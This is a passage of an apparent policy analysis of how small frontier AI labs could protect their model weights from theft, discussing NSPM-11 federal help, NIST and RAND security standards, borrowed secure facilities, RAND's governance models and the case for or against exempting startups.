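The main federal offer of help is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. Trump issued it about a week before the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, so the deadline passed in early October.

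The partnerships may include intelligence about attackers, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, better protection for data centres, and security research that companies can't do alone. They may also include technical support like that given to defence suppliers, which could matter a lot to a startup with no government contract.

The memorandum sets no minimum size or revenue, so a small frontier lab could qualify. But it doesn't entitle any company to assistance, and the work depends on funding. If agencies have few people to spare, they may start with companies whose models the military already uses. They may also consider a secretive lab with no product less urgent, although its unreleased model could be just as valuable to steal.

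A startup should probably begin with the NSA's AI Security Center, which belongs to the part of the NSA that already works with defence contractors, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with frontier developers, but its future role is uncertain. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, has lost about a third of its staff in a year. Horizon recruits AI specialists for government, so it has a reason to stress staff shortages, but a cut of that size would limit what any agency could offer.

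The most valuable help a government could offer might be to test a lab's defenses by attacking them, but it is unclear whether the memorandum's "joint AI red-team exercises" would test a company's network or only its models. Existing agreements tend to cover models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). That access lets CAISI test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether a spy could steal it.

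Government help with vetting could give small labs a check they can't buy, because only the government can search intelligence files. Just Security also proposes that Congress override California's disclosure rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs, so that a lab wouldn't have to show a suspected agent the evidence. But a startup might have to reject a researcher without knowing why, and the researcher couldn't correct a mistake.

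The memorandum doesn't name any companies, and agencies have good reasons to keep such help secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a small lab has received any. The Energy Department does work with young companies, but through a research programme meant to speed up science rather than protect weights. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Periodic Labs and Radical AI, two startups that apply AI to science, among 24 organisations with agreements under that programme.

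### Standards in preparation

A startup can use public standards without anyone's permission. In July 2026, NIST (2026) held a two-day workshop on data-centre security. Its programme included a "RAND SL3 Standard", a CAISI framework for AI data centres and the SL5 Task Force's work.

The SL3 standard could be the most useful of these to a small lab. RAND's 2024 benchmarks were only guidance, whereas with a full standard an outside assessor could check whether a lab had reached SL3. But the programme gives only the standard's title.

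NIST's draft on data-centre security is voluntary, but it may become mandatory for government contractors. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that this happened with earlier NIST publications. A startup that hopes to sell to the government would do well to follow the draft when it designs a cluster.

### Borrowing someone else's security

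A startup doesn't have dozens of security staff, and advice and standards don't provide them. It could instead put its weights under the protection of an organisation that has those staff. The levels in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not official ratings.

| Route | Level it might reach | Independence | Foreign staff | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | SL3 or SL4, for the copy used in classified work | Government checks on owners and managers, and limits on control of the model | Largely excluded from the classified work | Time to find a sponsor, then months for clearances |
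| Shared high-security facility | SL4, and perhaps SL5 later | The operator decides who and what may enter | Probably restricted if the government owns it | Years, if someone first has to build it |
| Hosting by a national laboratory | Perhaps SL4, for running a finished model | The laboratory sets the rules and priorities | Largely excluded from classified areas | Months to negotiate, then competition for machines |
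| Hosting by a large AI company | About SL3 | Dependence on a competitor | Few new limits | Probably months |
| Merger with a large AI company | About SL3 | Lost | Few new limits | Months for the deal, and longer to combine systems |

A startup needs a sponsor to get security clearances, and a classified contract provides one. But the contract protects the government's secrets and the copy of the model that works with them, while the original weights may stay in an ordinary cluster.

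The contract could also reduce the startup's control over its own model. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with limited exceptions. Founders who want the power to withdraw a dangerous model might find these terms harder to accept than the security rules.

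Small labs could avoid some of this if they could rent space in a shared facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 sites that use one-way data links and strict separation between systems. These sites would run trained models, so a startup would still need a secure place for training. NSPM-11 calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities, but these are for national security agencies.

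National laboratories already have classified buildings, cleared staff and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. According to Horizon, the Energy Department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. These facilities suit a startup that wants to run a finished model for government scientists, but they are much less suitable for daily research because researchers without clearances couldn't enter the classified areas.

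Having a large AI company host the weights would be quicker, but they would be little safer than the host's own. The reported reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Moving to either one could help a startup at SL2, mainly by giving it a round-the-clock monitoring team. However, the host's staff, who work for a competitor, might be able to access the weights.

A merger would remove the conflict between competitors because the startup would no longer be independent. Its researchers could keep working without facing new citizenship rules, but their model would move into a company with far more staff and systems. If the buyer had more than $500 million in revenue, state laws that had exempted the startup would also apply to its weights.

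A borrowed secure facility protects a lab's weights only if the lab deletes every other copy or protects it equally well. Suppose the weights have a 10% chance per year of being stolen from a startup's own cluster and a 1% chance of being stolen from a borrowed facility. If the startup keeps copies in both places and the risks are independent, the total risk rises from 10% to 10.9%. It falls to 1% only if the startup deletes its own copy, which would also take away much of its freedom to experiment.

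### RAND's four governance models

Public policy could also push all labs towards better security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They compared four governance approaches for AI. The last column below, which is not from their paper, applies each approach to a startup without revenue.

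| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies | Would it reach the startup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High | Yes, if its model counts as high-risk |
| Authorisation to sell AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium | Only if it wants government customers |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low | Only if it joins |
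| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Only if it asks for help |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Only the first model is meant from the start to protect all high-risk AI models from state attackers. It would need a new law and an agency that could inspect companies, test their systems by attacking them, impose penalties and suspend operations. Its suggested risk tiers depend on the computing power used in training, so having no sales wouldn't exempt a lab.

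The current federal approach most resembles the fourth model. Mitch and colleagues expect it to produce uneven security, because market forces would still decide how much each company does on security. Government help could benefit a startup a lot if it takes protecting its weights seriously, but other startups could ignore the offer.

Certification would depend mainly on reputation to motivate labs. A lab with no customers has less to lose by not having a certificate, unless its investors insist on one.

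Mitch and colleagues also recommend proportionality, meaning rules that fit both a company's risk and its ability to carry them out. For most companies, risk and ability rise together, since a small firm usually holds less dangerous material. But a small frontier lab can have a very high risk and a security team of three, and proportionality alone doesn't determine whether risk or ability should count for more.

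### Whether small labs should be exempt

The case for exempting small labs is that strict rules could leave the field to the largest companies. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards may keep small firms out, weaken competition and help rivals in China that face looser rules. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

How serious this is depends on how much money the small firm has. On the earlier estimates, SL3 would cost the hypothetical lab 3 to 6% of its $2 billion over three years, which wouldn't drive it out of business. A lab with $200 million could also afford the $83 million run that makes it a frontier developer, but SL3 would take about 20 to 42% of its money, even without any extra charge for computing, and the rule could stop it from training at all.

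A requirement to reach SL4 would be harsher, and not only because of the cost. If the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are right, almost nobody could comply quickly. The large companies could keep selling their existing models while they improved their defences, if the law allowed it, but the hypothetical lab would have to keep spending with no income. It might have to merge, which would leave fewer places to steal from but give the largest companies more control over AI.

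The argument against exempting startups is that a thief needs only one copy. Suppose five labs have equally capable models. Four larger labs each have a 5% chance per year of losing their weights, and an exempt startup has a 40% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses its weights in a year is 51%. Cutting the risk at each of the four larger labs to 1% would lower this only to 42%, while cutting the startup's risk to 5% would lower it to 23%. Securing the startup would help less if attackers who failed there then tried harder elsewhere.

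This argument holds only when the small lab's model is about as dangerous as other labs' models. Exempting a company well behind the frontier adds little risk, because a state can get an equally good open-weight model. California's exemption makes sense for those companies, but it also covers a startup at the frontier that has no sales. The legislature foresaw part of this problem when it acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new laws may then be necessary.

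Revenue is a poor measure of danger or ability to pay. California's law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", yet base the weight-security duty on revenue. A threshold based on a model's measured abilities would fit that aim better, though a startup might not know until late in training whether its model would cross it. Computing power is easier to predict, but a threshold based on it would miss a lab that found a much more efficient method. Spending on computing would at least show whether a company could afford protection.

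A workable rule might require SL3 of any lab whose model passes a capability or computing threshold, give labs time to comply, and offer government testing and vetting to those that can't buy their own. The shortage of assessors that held up the Pentagon's programme should be less of a problem, because there are far fewer frontier labs than defence suppliers. But SL3 would still leave the weights exposed to states, so a startup might reasonably object to paying to comply with a rule that doesn't solve the problem it is meant to address.

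California could change its threshold. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. SSI is already well-resourced, though it has no revenue.
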